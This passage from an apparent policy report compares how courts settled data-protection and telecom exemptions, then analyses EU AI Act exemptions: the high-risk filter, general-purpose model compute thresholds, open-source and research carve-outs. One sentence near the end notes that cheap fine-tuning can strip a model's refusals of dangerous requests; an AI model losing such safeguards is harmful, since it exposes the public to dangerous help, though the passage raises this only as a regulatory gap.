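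In Europe, the answer depends on how closely the recruiter follows the ranking, which Maria can't see. If the recruiter nearly always rejects people ranked below 100, *SCHUFA* suggests that the ranking counts as the decision, even though somebody read her CV. The argument is stronger if an outside vendor produced the ranking, because the employer may be unable to explain it, just as the bank couldn't explain OQ's score. If the employer runs its own software, it can answer her questions, so the gap in legal protection that worried the judges is smaller.

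Under Californian law, the answer depends instead on how carefully the recruiter read the applications. Reading 400 CVs takes more than 13 hours at two minutes each, but a little over an hour at ten seconds each, which is hardly enough time to analyse anything except the rank. The employer would call both human review, and usually only its own records could show which kind Maria's application got.

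## What do these histories have in common, and where do they differ?

The hiring laws in New York City and Colorado have no authoritative court ruling yet, which is normal for young provisions. Most of the older ones waited a long time for theirs. The table below compares fifteen disputes, using four rules:

- **Text** is the year in which a legislature first adopted the disputed words, even if a later law repeats them. The 1995 directive already contained the contract and legitimate-interests grounds and the rule on "solely" automated decisions, so their clocks start in 1995 and not with the GDPR.
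- **Ruling** is the first answer from the Court of Justice or the US Supreme Court. Where neither has answered, it is the leading appeals court decision. The number in brackets is the difference in calendar years.
- **Settled** means that a top court has answered the question, or that regulators and companies have followed one unchallenged reading for years.
- **Coverage** is wider if the reading that prevailed left more people or conduct subject to duties or liability. A narrow reading of an exemption therefore counts as wider coverage.

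| Provision and question | Text | Ruling (years later) | Settled | Who decided | Coverage | Lawmakers since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household exemption, web pages | 1995 | 2003 (8) | 2003 | Court of Justice | Wider | Repeated it in 2016 |
| Household exemption, home cameras | 1995 | 2014 (19) | 2014 | Court of Justice | Wider | Repeated it in 2016 |
| Journalism exemption | 1995 | 2008 (13) | 2008 | Court of Justice | Narrower | Dropped "solely" in 2016 |
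| Contract and legitimate interests, targeted ads | 1995 | 2023 (28) | 2023 | EDPB, then Court of Justice | Wider | Added a consent rule for the largest platforms in 2022 |
| "Personal data", coded data | 1995 | 2016 (21) | 2025 | Court of Justice | Wider in 2016, narrower in 2025 | Debating amendments |
| "Solely" automated decisions, credit scores | 1995 | 2023 (28) | 2023 | Court of Justice | Wider | Repeated it in 2016 |
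| EU hosting exemption, active hosts | 2000 | 2010 (10) | 2010 | Court of Justice | Wider | Repeated it in 2022 |
| EU open internet rules, zero-rating | 2015 | 2020 (5) | 2021 | Court of Justice | Wider | No change |
| Autodialer | 1991 | 2021 (30) | 2021 | Supreme Court | Narrower | No change |
| "Information service", internet access | 1996 | 2005 (9) | Not settled | FCC and courts | Narrower, with reversals | No change |
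| Common carrier exemption, carriers' other business | 1914 | 2018 (104) | 2018, in practice | Ninth Circuit | Wider | No change |
| "Unfair" practices, data security | 1938 | 2015 (77) | Not settled | FTC, then Third Circuit | Wider | Added a test in 1994 |
| Section 230, users' posts | 1996 | 1997 (1) | Not settled | Fourth Circuit, then others | Narrower | Added an exception in 2018 |
| New York City hiring tools | 2021 | None | Not settled | City department | Narrower | No change |
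| Colorado's "substantial factor" | 2024 | None | Not settled | Legislature | Narrower | Replaced the law in 2026 |

Thirteen of the provisions have a ruling, and the median wait for it was 19 years. Disputes can last longer than that, because a ruling doesn't always settle the question. The disputes over internet access and Section 230 have both been open for 30 years.

Legislatures did little to change what courts had decided. EU lawmakers repeated the household exemption after *Lindqvist* and *Ryneš*, and Congress's 2018 exception to Section 230 did not change the general rule. Colorado's legislature did replace its test, but before any court had interpreted the original.

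### Most of the wait came before the dispute

The European intervals look different when measured from the conduct, complaint or ban that led to each case. By that measure, the Court of Justice ruled after five years on Lindqvist's web pages, the Jehovah's Witnesses' notes, Meta's ads and OQ's credit score. It ruled after six years on the tennis association's sale of addresses and the comments sent to Deloitte, and after seven on Ryneš's camera. These cases had little in common except their route to the Court, so that route seems to take roughly five to seven years. The ruling on OQ's score came 28 years after the text was adopted, but she didn't complain until the twenty-third year.

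Complaints that never reach the Court can be just as slow. In noyb's *DSB (Austria)*, a list of its cases involving the Austrian regulator, closed cases had taken a little over two years on average, and pending ones had waited almost three. About five years after the GDPR took effect, regulators had not decided 85.9% of the more than 800 complaints that noyb counted. Noyb is a campaign group with an interest in making regulators look slow, and it brings harder cases than most people do. But some of the delays it reports are hard to excuse. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Austrian regulator took from January 2019 to August 2025 to order YouTube to give one user a full copy of his data.

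Regulators spend some of this time deciding whether to hear a complaint. In August 2021 noyb complained about a Belgian broadcaster's cookie banners. The Belgian regulator proposed to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of procedure, and the EDPB (2026) didn't order it to examine the complaint until May 2026. Even a decision may not end the matter. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator hadn't assessed whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The court confirmed the violations and sent the case back.

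A new EU regulation is meant to speed up cross-border complaints from April 2027. According to Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling*, standard investigations will be limited to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The Irish regulator needed about 40 months to draft its decision on Facebook's ads, so the limit could make a real difference if regulators respect it. But it doesn't apply to courts, where the Ryneš case spent more than six years after the regulator's decision.

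### Which explanations survive

A court's starting presumption best predicts whether coverage widens or narrows. The Court of Justice interprets exemptions strictly, and coverage widened in six of its eight rows. It widened in only two of the seven American rows, both about the FTC's authority over a company. The clearest counterexample is the journalism exemption, which the Court read broadly although it came from the same directive as the household exemption. The Court's 2025 ruling on coded data also narrowed coverage, but that case was about a definition, to which the presumption doesn't directly apply.

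The right at stake might explain the journalism exemption and Section 230, but it doesn't explain the household exemption. It doesn't reliably explain cases about expression either, since hosting services carry their users' speech, yet the marketplace in *Russmedia* lost.

Damages bring cases to court, but they don't seem to get legal questions settled sooner. The autodialer definition attracted far more lawsuits than the household exemption, yet it took 11 years longer to settle than the question about home cameras. Large damages may make judges wary of wide readings, as the party invitation example in *ACA International* suggests. But *Russmedia*, also a claim for damages, widened coverage.

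The European Commission's faster decision against Meta suggests that having a single regulator can shorten the regulator's part of the process. ICCL's *5 years* (2023), a campaign report, calls Ireland the "bottleneck" of enforcement and finds little sign that a lack of money is the main cause. Gentile and Lynskey's *Deficient by Design?* (2022) asks whether the GDPR's cross-border procedures are themselves at fault. Regulators' duty to hear complaints also takes up a lot of their time, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025).

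Having a single regulator does not guarantee a settled meaning, though. The FCC alone classified internet access, and it reversed itself three times. National regulators across the EU applied the open internet rules, yet the dispute over zero-rating ended within six years.

Access to the final court seems to matter more than the number of regulators. A Budapest court could send its question about Telenor directly to the EU Court of Justice, whereas the autodialer question went through several appeals courts before reaching the US Supreme Court. But a judge still has to refer the question, and the Cologne court didn't when it ruled on Meta's AI training.

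Deference to agencies explains why the FCC could keep changing the meaning of "information service", but not the direction of each change. Deference also had limits, since a court rejected the FCC's autodialer reading in 2018, when *Chevron* was still in force.

The remaining factor, how much business depends on one reading, explains court decisions poorly. It fits the survival of the broad reading of Section 230, but the Court of Justice disrupted targeted advertising, German credit scoring and zero-rating packages that customers were already using. It also ruled against a practice that a regulator had approved. According to the European Law Blog (2024), the Hessian regulator found it lawful for SCHUFA to keep records of people's debt relief for longer than the public register did. The Court rejected that practice on the same day it ruled on credit scores.

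Once an industry relies on weak enforcement, stricter enforcement can become harder. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) examines the automatic auctions that decide which ads a web page shows. Before 2018, companies could argue that the data they used weren't personal because they didn't include names. Regulators left the system alone for so long that it became too large and interwoven to regulate easily with data protection law. A company that expects a strict ruling may therefore still gain from growing quickly before it comes.

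### Disputes that never reach a judge

All of this evidence comes from disputes that somebody thought worth fighting. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that such disputes are not a representative sample. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out their reasoning. Let P be the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning and D the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Let J be the amount at stake, C what a trial would cost both sides together, and S what settling would cost them. The case goes to trial only if

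P − D > (C − S) / J

As an invented example, suppose $1 million is at stake and the two sides together would spend $250,000 on a trial or $50,000 on a settlement. Both sides do better by settling unless their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Whether they differ that much depends on how close the facts are to the legal line. Both sides judge the facts with some error. A plaintiff who thinks the defendant's conduct was exactly on the line puts its chance of winning at 50%. If the defendant sees the facts as one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely estimates scatter) more favourable to itself, it puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to court. If even the plaintiff thinks the facts are two standard deviations on the defendant's side of the line, the same disagreement produces estimates of about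 2% and 0.1%, and the case settles.

Courts therefore see mostly borderline conduct. Hundreds of millions of Europeans rely on the household exemption every day to keep private address books, and nobody needed a ruling on whether those are exempt. The table's two rows on that exemption both involve people who fell outside it, so the table probably makes exemptions look narrower than they are in ordinary life.

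Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions, but this has received only modest support. Their basic point about selection has held up much better. In one study of medical malpractice, 10% of claims that involved a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. But selection is only partial, and Klerman and Lee argue in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that the share of cases plaintiffs win can still reveal something about the law. This gives some support to comparing European and American courts, as long as the comparison takes into account how disputes are filtered before they reach court in each system.

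Those filters differ considerably between countries. Klerman and Lee report that about two-thirds of American cases settle, but that often a fifth or fewer do elsewhere. In Europe, campaigners select some of the cases. noyb says it brings "standard-setting" cases to get rulings from the highest courts, and that it weighs the chances of success and the choice of country beforehand. This selection could tilt European rulings towards strict readings, but it can't explain *Lindqvist* or *Ryneš*, where the authorities had pursued an individual.

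The table also omits regulators' decisions that nobody appeals. The EDPB's *Register of final one-stop-shop decisions* lists 1,341 decisions in cross-border cases, very few of which could reach the EU courts in Luxembourg.

The fifteen disputes are also hand-picked, and well-known cases tend to have surprising results. Nor are they independent. Eight of the rows come from one court that follows its own earlier rulings, and six of those eight concern words from the same directive. The contrast between six of eight rows and two of seven is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the rows were independent.

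The largest gap in the evidence is probably the exemptions that nobody contested. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) used software to count the words that impose and lift duties in American federal law, and found about one lifting word for every five or six imposing ones. They distinguish carveouts, which are exceptions written into a rule, from dispensations, such as a waiver for one company. Every exemption in the table is a carveout, so the table would not show a regulator quietly excusing individual firms.

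American agencies also face fewer checks when they lift a duty than when they impose one. A company that has to pay for a new duty has a good reason to sue, while the people an exemption harms may not know about it and may struggle to establish a right to sue. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from some water pollution rules because, an official later said, this was "not an important area to deal with". For decades, ships discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes that carried zebra mussels and other invasive species. The exemption reached a federal appeals court only in 2008.

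## Which exemptions in the EU AI Act are still undefined?

The EU AI Act's exemptions are at the start of the process the older provisions went through. The European Commission has published guidance on several of them, but the heaviest duties they remove won't apply until December 2027.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped indiscriminately off the internet. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. These systems include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. For chatbots and deepfakes, companies mainly have to tell people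 that they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes almost no duties on most other AI, which a diagram by the European Parliament's research service marks "not regulated".

### When is software an "AI system"?

The Act applies only to what Article 3(1) defines as an AI system, "a machine-based system" with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, whether or not it adapts after release. Most of these words fit nearly any program, so whether the Act covers a program depends largely on "infers". A payroll program that multiplies hours by wages follows rules that a person wrote, and Recital 12 excludes such programs. Software that has learned from past loans which borrowers tend to default does infer.

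It is harder to tell whether the Act covers simple statistics. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude basic data processing, simple forecasts such as predicting tomorrow's price from an average, and some uses of established methods, including logistic regression, to speed up mathematical optimisation. Lenders have long used logistic regression to calculate credit scores, so a lender could argue that its score isn't AI. A regulator could answer that fitting a model to past loans is machine learning, which the same guidelines include. The regulator's reading seems better, because Annex III lists credit scoring and the lender's reading would remove many ordinary scores from it.

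### National security, private use and open source

Article 2(3) exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service buys face-recognition software and lets the police use it to look for burglars, then under Recital 24 the Act covers the police use.

It is less clear who decides whether a purpose concerns national security. A government might argue that it decides, since the article leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. In 2020 the Court of Justice held, in cases about telephone and internet records, that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But those cases concerned duties on private telecom companies, while the AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. A security contractor therefore has a better argument under the AI Act than the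 governments had in those cases.

Article 2(10) exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". This resembles the household exemption in data protection law, but "non-professional" is new. The Act's definition of a deployer contains almost the same exclusion without the word "purely". A wide reading would exempt anything people do unpaid and outside work, while a narrow reading, borrowed from *Lindqvist*, would not exempt publishing something to everybody. Somebody who publicly posts a deepfake of a neighbour as a joke would have to label it under the narrow reading but not under the wide one.

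The question became more serious on 2 December 2026, when a ban on using AI to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, added the ban to the Act. Many people who use a "nudification" app on a classmate or a former partner presumably do so privately. Read literally, Article 2(10) could exempt them, although the ban would still cover the company that offers the app. The recitals explaining the ban mention that criminal law may also apply, but not Article 2(10). A court that followed *Ryneš* could hold that an activity aimed at another person isn't purely personal.

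The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) leaves open whether a company that earns money from hosting its software can use it. Recital 103 supports a narrow reading, since it excludes AI components that are sold or otherwise monetised, for instance through paid support or a software platform. But the recital is about components, not the whole systems that Article 2(12) exempts.

This dispute matters less than the wording suggests, because the exemption leaves the Act's heavier duties in place and lifts only minimal ones. For a photo sorter, the main duty lifted is to support staff in learning about AI, and the Omnibus has softened even that. Whether its software counts as high-risk matters much more to an open-source provider.

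### The high-risk filter

The exemption with the most at stake is the high-risk filter in Article 6(3), which lets some systems on the Annex III list escape the high-risk category. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no filter, so every system on the list would have been high-risk. Under the final text, a provider can use the filter if its system meets at least one of four conditions:

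1. The system performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act doesn't define "narrow", "improve" or "preparatory". The Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026 but missed the deadline. A senior official explained the delay by saying that the guidance needed to provide legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according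 to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The final version had not appeared by late November.

The draft doesn't bind courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards it as a strong indication of how the Commission will assess systems.

According to the draft, the four conditions "must be interpreted narrowly" because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice gave the same reason for its strict reading of the household exemption. The Commission's examples show what this means for each condition:

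- **Narrow procedural task:** Software may convert files, detect duplicates or sort applications by school grade. It fails if it gives applications a score or labels documents "useful" or "less useful".
- **Improving finished work:** Software may make a text clearer or flag contradictions in it, but it may not produce a substantially different result.
- **Detecting patterns:** Software may show that a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern. It may not work out its own criteria from the old marks and propose a new one.
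- **Preparatory task:** Software may show an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim. It fails if it recommends what to do about the claim.

Under the second condition, the European Commission allows software to flag contradictions but also writes that an improvement should not change anybody's rights or legal position. The two statements are difficult to reconcile, because an official who learns of a contradiction in a finished refusal may well reverse it, which changes the applicant's legal position. The third condition suits this case better, since it allows the outcome to change after a proper human review.

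Article 6(3) begins by exempting systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including those that don't materially influence a decision. The Commission uses this general principle to narrow the filter's four conditions, but doesn't let a provider rely on the principle alone. On the Commission's reading, a system that poses no significant risk of harm but meets none of the conditions is still classified as high-risk.

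### Profiling rules out the filter

A system that profiles people can't use the filter, even if it meets one of the conditions. Software that evaluates a person's health, reliability or performance at work profiles them. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting who will repay a loan is.

The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It could meet the third condition because it only checks decisions against earlier ones. But if it also evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and cannot use the filter, even though the high-risk rules were mainly meant to protect applicants.

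This rule probably matters more than the four conditions. Software for hiring, credit and insurance is valuable largely because it evaluates people, and evaluating people from personal data is likely to count as profiling. The filter is therefore mostly useful for software that handles documents.

### Two systems put through the filter

A ministry might buy software to help process visa applications, a use listed in Annex III. The software scans each file, converts it to text, sorts the documents into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and marks exact duplicates. Sorting by document type requires no judgement about the applicant, so the task is narrow and procedural. The software handles personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone, so it isn't profiling. It is therefore exempt from the high-risk category, as the European Commission accepts for a very similar system. The provider would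 lose the exemption if an update made the software rank the documents by relevance.

Hiring is also on the list, and the software that ranked 400 job applicants in the shortlist example doesn't qualify for an exemption. Ranking applicants requires judgement, so the task wasn't narrow and procedural. No person had completed an assessment that the software could improve or check. Its output wasn't preparatory, because it evaluated particular applicants instead of giving the recruiter general information. It also profiled them, which would rule out an exemption anyway.

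The ranking software is high-risk at both companies, including the one that has a recruiter read all 400 CVs and could escape the rules in California and New York City. The AI Act classifies a system by what its provider intends it to do, and the European Commission writes that a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification simply by requiring a person to be involved.

A provider might try to split a system that ranks job applicants into three AI agents. One extracts each applicant's work history, another compares it with the job advertisement, and a third sorts the list. On its own, the first agent might be exempt as a narrow procedural tool. Under its draft guidelines, the Commission would assess the three as one system because their joint output materially influences the decision. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in *SCHUFA*, where a credit agency and a bank had divided the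 work. Procedural tools could still be exempt if they are genuinely separable and don't feed into the assessment of an individual case. The draft is less clear about who counts as the provider when an employer links agents from different vendors. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities are divided among companies.

### A disclaimer may not be enough

A company that sells a general assistant "for all your work" may never mention hiring, or may forbid it in its terms of service. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If these present the assistant as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses such as hiring, the European Commission would treat it as intended for them, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of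 service wouldn't help if the company's examples or marketing effectively promoted those uses.

A provider's best objection is that the Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If an employer uses the assistant to rank applicants when the instructions clearly prohibit it, that looks like misuse, even if it was easy to foresee. The Commission's approach risks treating foreseeable uses as intended ones. But without some rule of this kind, a company could profit from a high-risk use while disclaiming it in small print.

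The disclaimer also affects who has the duties. If the provider has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, an employer that changes the assistant's purpose by using it to rank applicants can become the provider under Article 25. The employer must then meet requirements written for the company that built the system, perhaps without knowing how the system works.

### Nobody checks the filter in advance

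Each provider decides whether the filter applies. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted providers to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object. The final Act requires no approval, but the provider must write down its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, they can fine the provider and order it to comply.

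Providers that use the filter must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council kept it, writing in the Omnibus that registration "remains crucial" for supervision and public accountability. However, providers no longer have to summarise why their system isn't high-risk or list the countries where they sell it. A journalist will be able to see that a provider considers its hiring software "preparatory", but not why. Entries for migration and policing, including the visa software, go into a section that the public can't read.

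Registration still leaves more of a record than New York City's hiring rules do. But a provider that uses the filter has to accept that its system is on the Annex III list. A provider that concludes its system isn't on the list has nothing to document or register under Article 6, and that may be the more tempting route.

### The duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, and moved them:

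| Systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Lawmakers gave two main reasons: late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards matter because a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026.

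The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" before anyone had to apply it. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The delay will probably postpone court rulings by more than 16 months. If someone complained on the first day of the new timetable and the case took the usual five to seven years, a ruling on the filter would come between late 2032 and late 2034. Under the original dates, it would have come between mid-2031 and mid-2033.

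The Omnibus also preserves a grace period that could keep many systems out of court for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

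So the meaning of "significant changes" is also open to dispute. Recital 177 equates the term with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the system's initial conformity assessment. But systems from before the deadline never needed that assessment. It isn't obvious whether retraining a hiring model every month changes its design, and companies have a strong incentive to say that it doesn't.

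The Omnibus could speed up rulings by giving the AI Office exclusive power over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Only the EU courts can review the Office's decisions, so these cases don't need a referral from a national judge. The time saved may be modest, because the dispute between the SRB and the data protection supervisor also went straight to the EU courts and still took six years.

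### Should the filter be wider?

The business case for a wider filter starts with the Annex III list, which covers whole activities such as recruitment and so includes both software that rejects applicants and software that tidies up their files. Providers have to pay for documentation, testing and oversight before they sell a high-risk system, and small companies can least afford it. Not knowing whether a system is high-risk also costs companies money. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI examined 106 business uses of AI and, for 40% of them, couldn't tell whether they would be high-risk under the proposed Act.

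Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the Article 6(3) filter could be narrower than many providers expect. Providers' strongest legal argument for a broader reading is the general principle at the start of the article. They can argue that the legislature meant to exempt any system that poses no significant risk, and that the four conditions only identify typical cases. But the text ties the principle to the conditions, so a court would have to read them as examples even though they look like a complete list.

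Civil society groups opposed the filter from the beginning. In September 2023, more than a hundred organisations asked lawmakers to remove it and go back to treating every listed use as high-risk, arguing that it let the companies with the most to gain decide whether the law applied to them. When the Commission proposed to drop registration, the EU's data protection authorities added that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

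New York's low compliance rate supports the groups' concern about self-assessment but is weaker evidence on how wide the conditions should be. Lawmakers could have given companies a somewhat wider filter in exchange for publishing their reasons, so that competitors, applicants and journalists could check the claims. The Omnibus removed the summary of reasons without widening the filter, which reduced public scrutiny and did little for the companies that find the conditions too strict.

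Under the Act, the Commission can still add or modify conditions by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within three months, extendable by another three. It could do so well before the first case on the filter reaches the Court of Justice.

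## What counts as a general-purpose AI model, and who escapes the duties?

The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, but the model behind a chatbot can write a poem, mark an essay or rank job applicants. The AI Act therefore sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Omnibus did not postpone them.

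Who has these duties depends on Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under *Recital 97*, it should be based on a model's key functional characteristics. A developer whose model translates and summarises in three languages can't tell from this wording whether the model is general enough.

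### From "significant generality" to a number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use the amount of computing that goes into training to identify these models, because the Commission decided that a precise list of capabilities wasn't feasible. Computing is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

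The number comes from another recital, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Parameters are the values that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens (10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹)).

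The Commission had first proposed 10²² FLOP. It raised the threshold tenfold because its examples of smaller models came from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the higher threshold, and another 126 that might have.

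The Commission allows exceptions to its criterion in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both parts of the criterion, but it isn't general-purpose because it does one narrow task. The same is true of a model that only turns lyrics into songs. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually capable. A model that only writes software is harder to classify. The Commission counts code as text, and the same skill can produce a payroll program or a video game, so the provider would probably struggle to argue that the model is narrow.

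In Kaplow's terms, the Commission has added a rule to be applied before a standard. Most developers can settle whether their model counts by calculating its training compute, and only unusual cases require arguing about whether the model is general. A judge could still start with that question.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The second threshold is in the EU AI Act itself. Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities"), or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's figure for general-purpose models.

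A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing long before they use it, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10²⁵.

The provider can argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a time when the strongest models use fifty times as much. It would submit test scores, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and details such as the model's size and training data. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The Commission then considers the scores and how far the model exceeds the threshold.

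A company whose model is over the threshold but well behind the field would have a good case for an exception, because the Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a moving standard. The threshold changes only if the Commission amends it by delegated act. As training runs grow, either the Commission will have to raise the threshold or more providers will have reason to ask for an exception.

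A provider can't use safety measures to argue that its model should leave the category, because the Commission treats them as a way of meeting the duties. The duties still apply while the Commission considers a request for an exception. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

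### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies that use AI adapt someone else's model, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data. The Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers. The Commission says the change must be significant and, as a rough guide, must have used more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk that is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The figures below are invented:

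| Modification | Original training | Limit | Computing used | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: a hospital fine-tunes a model on its reports | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²¹ (0.05% of the original) | No |
| Heavy: a company retrains it on new languages | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ (40% of the original) | Yes |
| Original unknown, no systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 5 × 10²² | Yes |
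| Original unknown, systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²² | No |

The company in the second row has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also have to assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission.

Not knowing how much computing the original model used almost never helps the company. A model in either category will normally have used more than that category's threshold, so a third of the real figure is higher than the substitute. If the original in the third row had taken 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the modification would have used less than 1% of that, and the company would not be a provider. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore create duties for its customers, unless they can make a reasonable estimate.

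The rule applies only to those who modify another developer's model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a model changed by its original developer remains the same model, however much computing the change takes. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

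The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of some changes. Fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the computing that trained a model can remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. That could increase the model's systemic risk, which is one of the changes the Commission cares about. The one-third criterion is only indicative, not a safe harbour, so the Commission could still treat whoever did this as a provider.

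### Free models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from the duties to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. A parallel provision exempts such providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The reasoning is that a model whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public is already transparent. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model doesn't reveal what data went into it.

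The Commission reads the conditions for the open-source exemption strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it allows only research, forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's licences for its Llama models have required a separate agreement above 700 million monthly users, although Meta calls the models open source. A licence may still include proportionate safety restrictions, for instance on uses that would seriously endanger the public.

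The provider also can't charge for the model, and the Commission counts several indirect ways of doing so:

- letting academics use the model for free while businesses pay;
- selling support without which the model doesn't work;
- offering the model only on the provider's own website, where users pay or see ads;
- requiring users to hand over personal data, except strictly for security.

Under the third item, a company that lets anyone download its model and also sells a hosted version for convenience can probably keep the exemption, because it isn't the model's exclusive host. The photo-sorting company in the opening example is in roughly this position, so the ban on charging separates it from the student less clearly than the word "monetisation" suggests.

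None of this reduces a provider's duties above the second threshold. The provider of an open-source model with systemic risk has every duty that the provider of a closed one has, and also has to assess risks from copies that it can't take back.

### Models that never leave the company

Three provisions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in development. Together they plainly cover a university laboratory's experiments. It is much less clear whether they cover a company that keeps its most capable model to itself and uses it to write software or design the next model.

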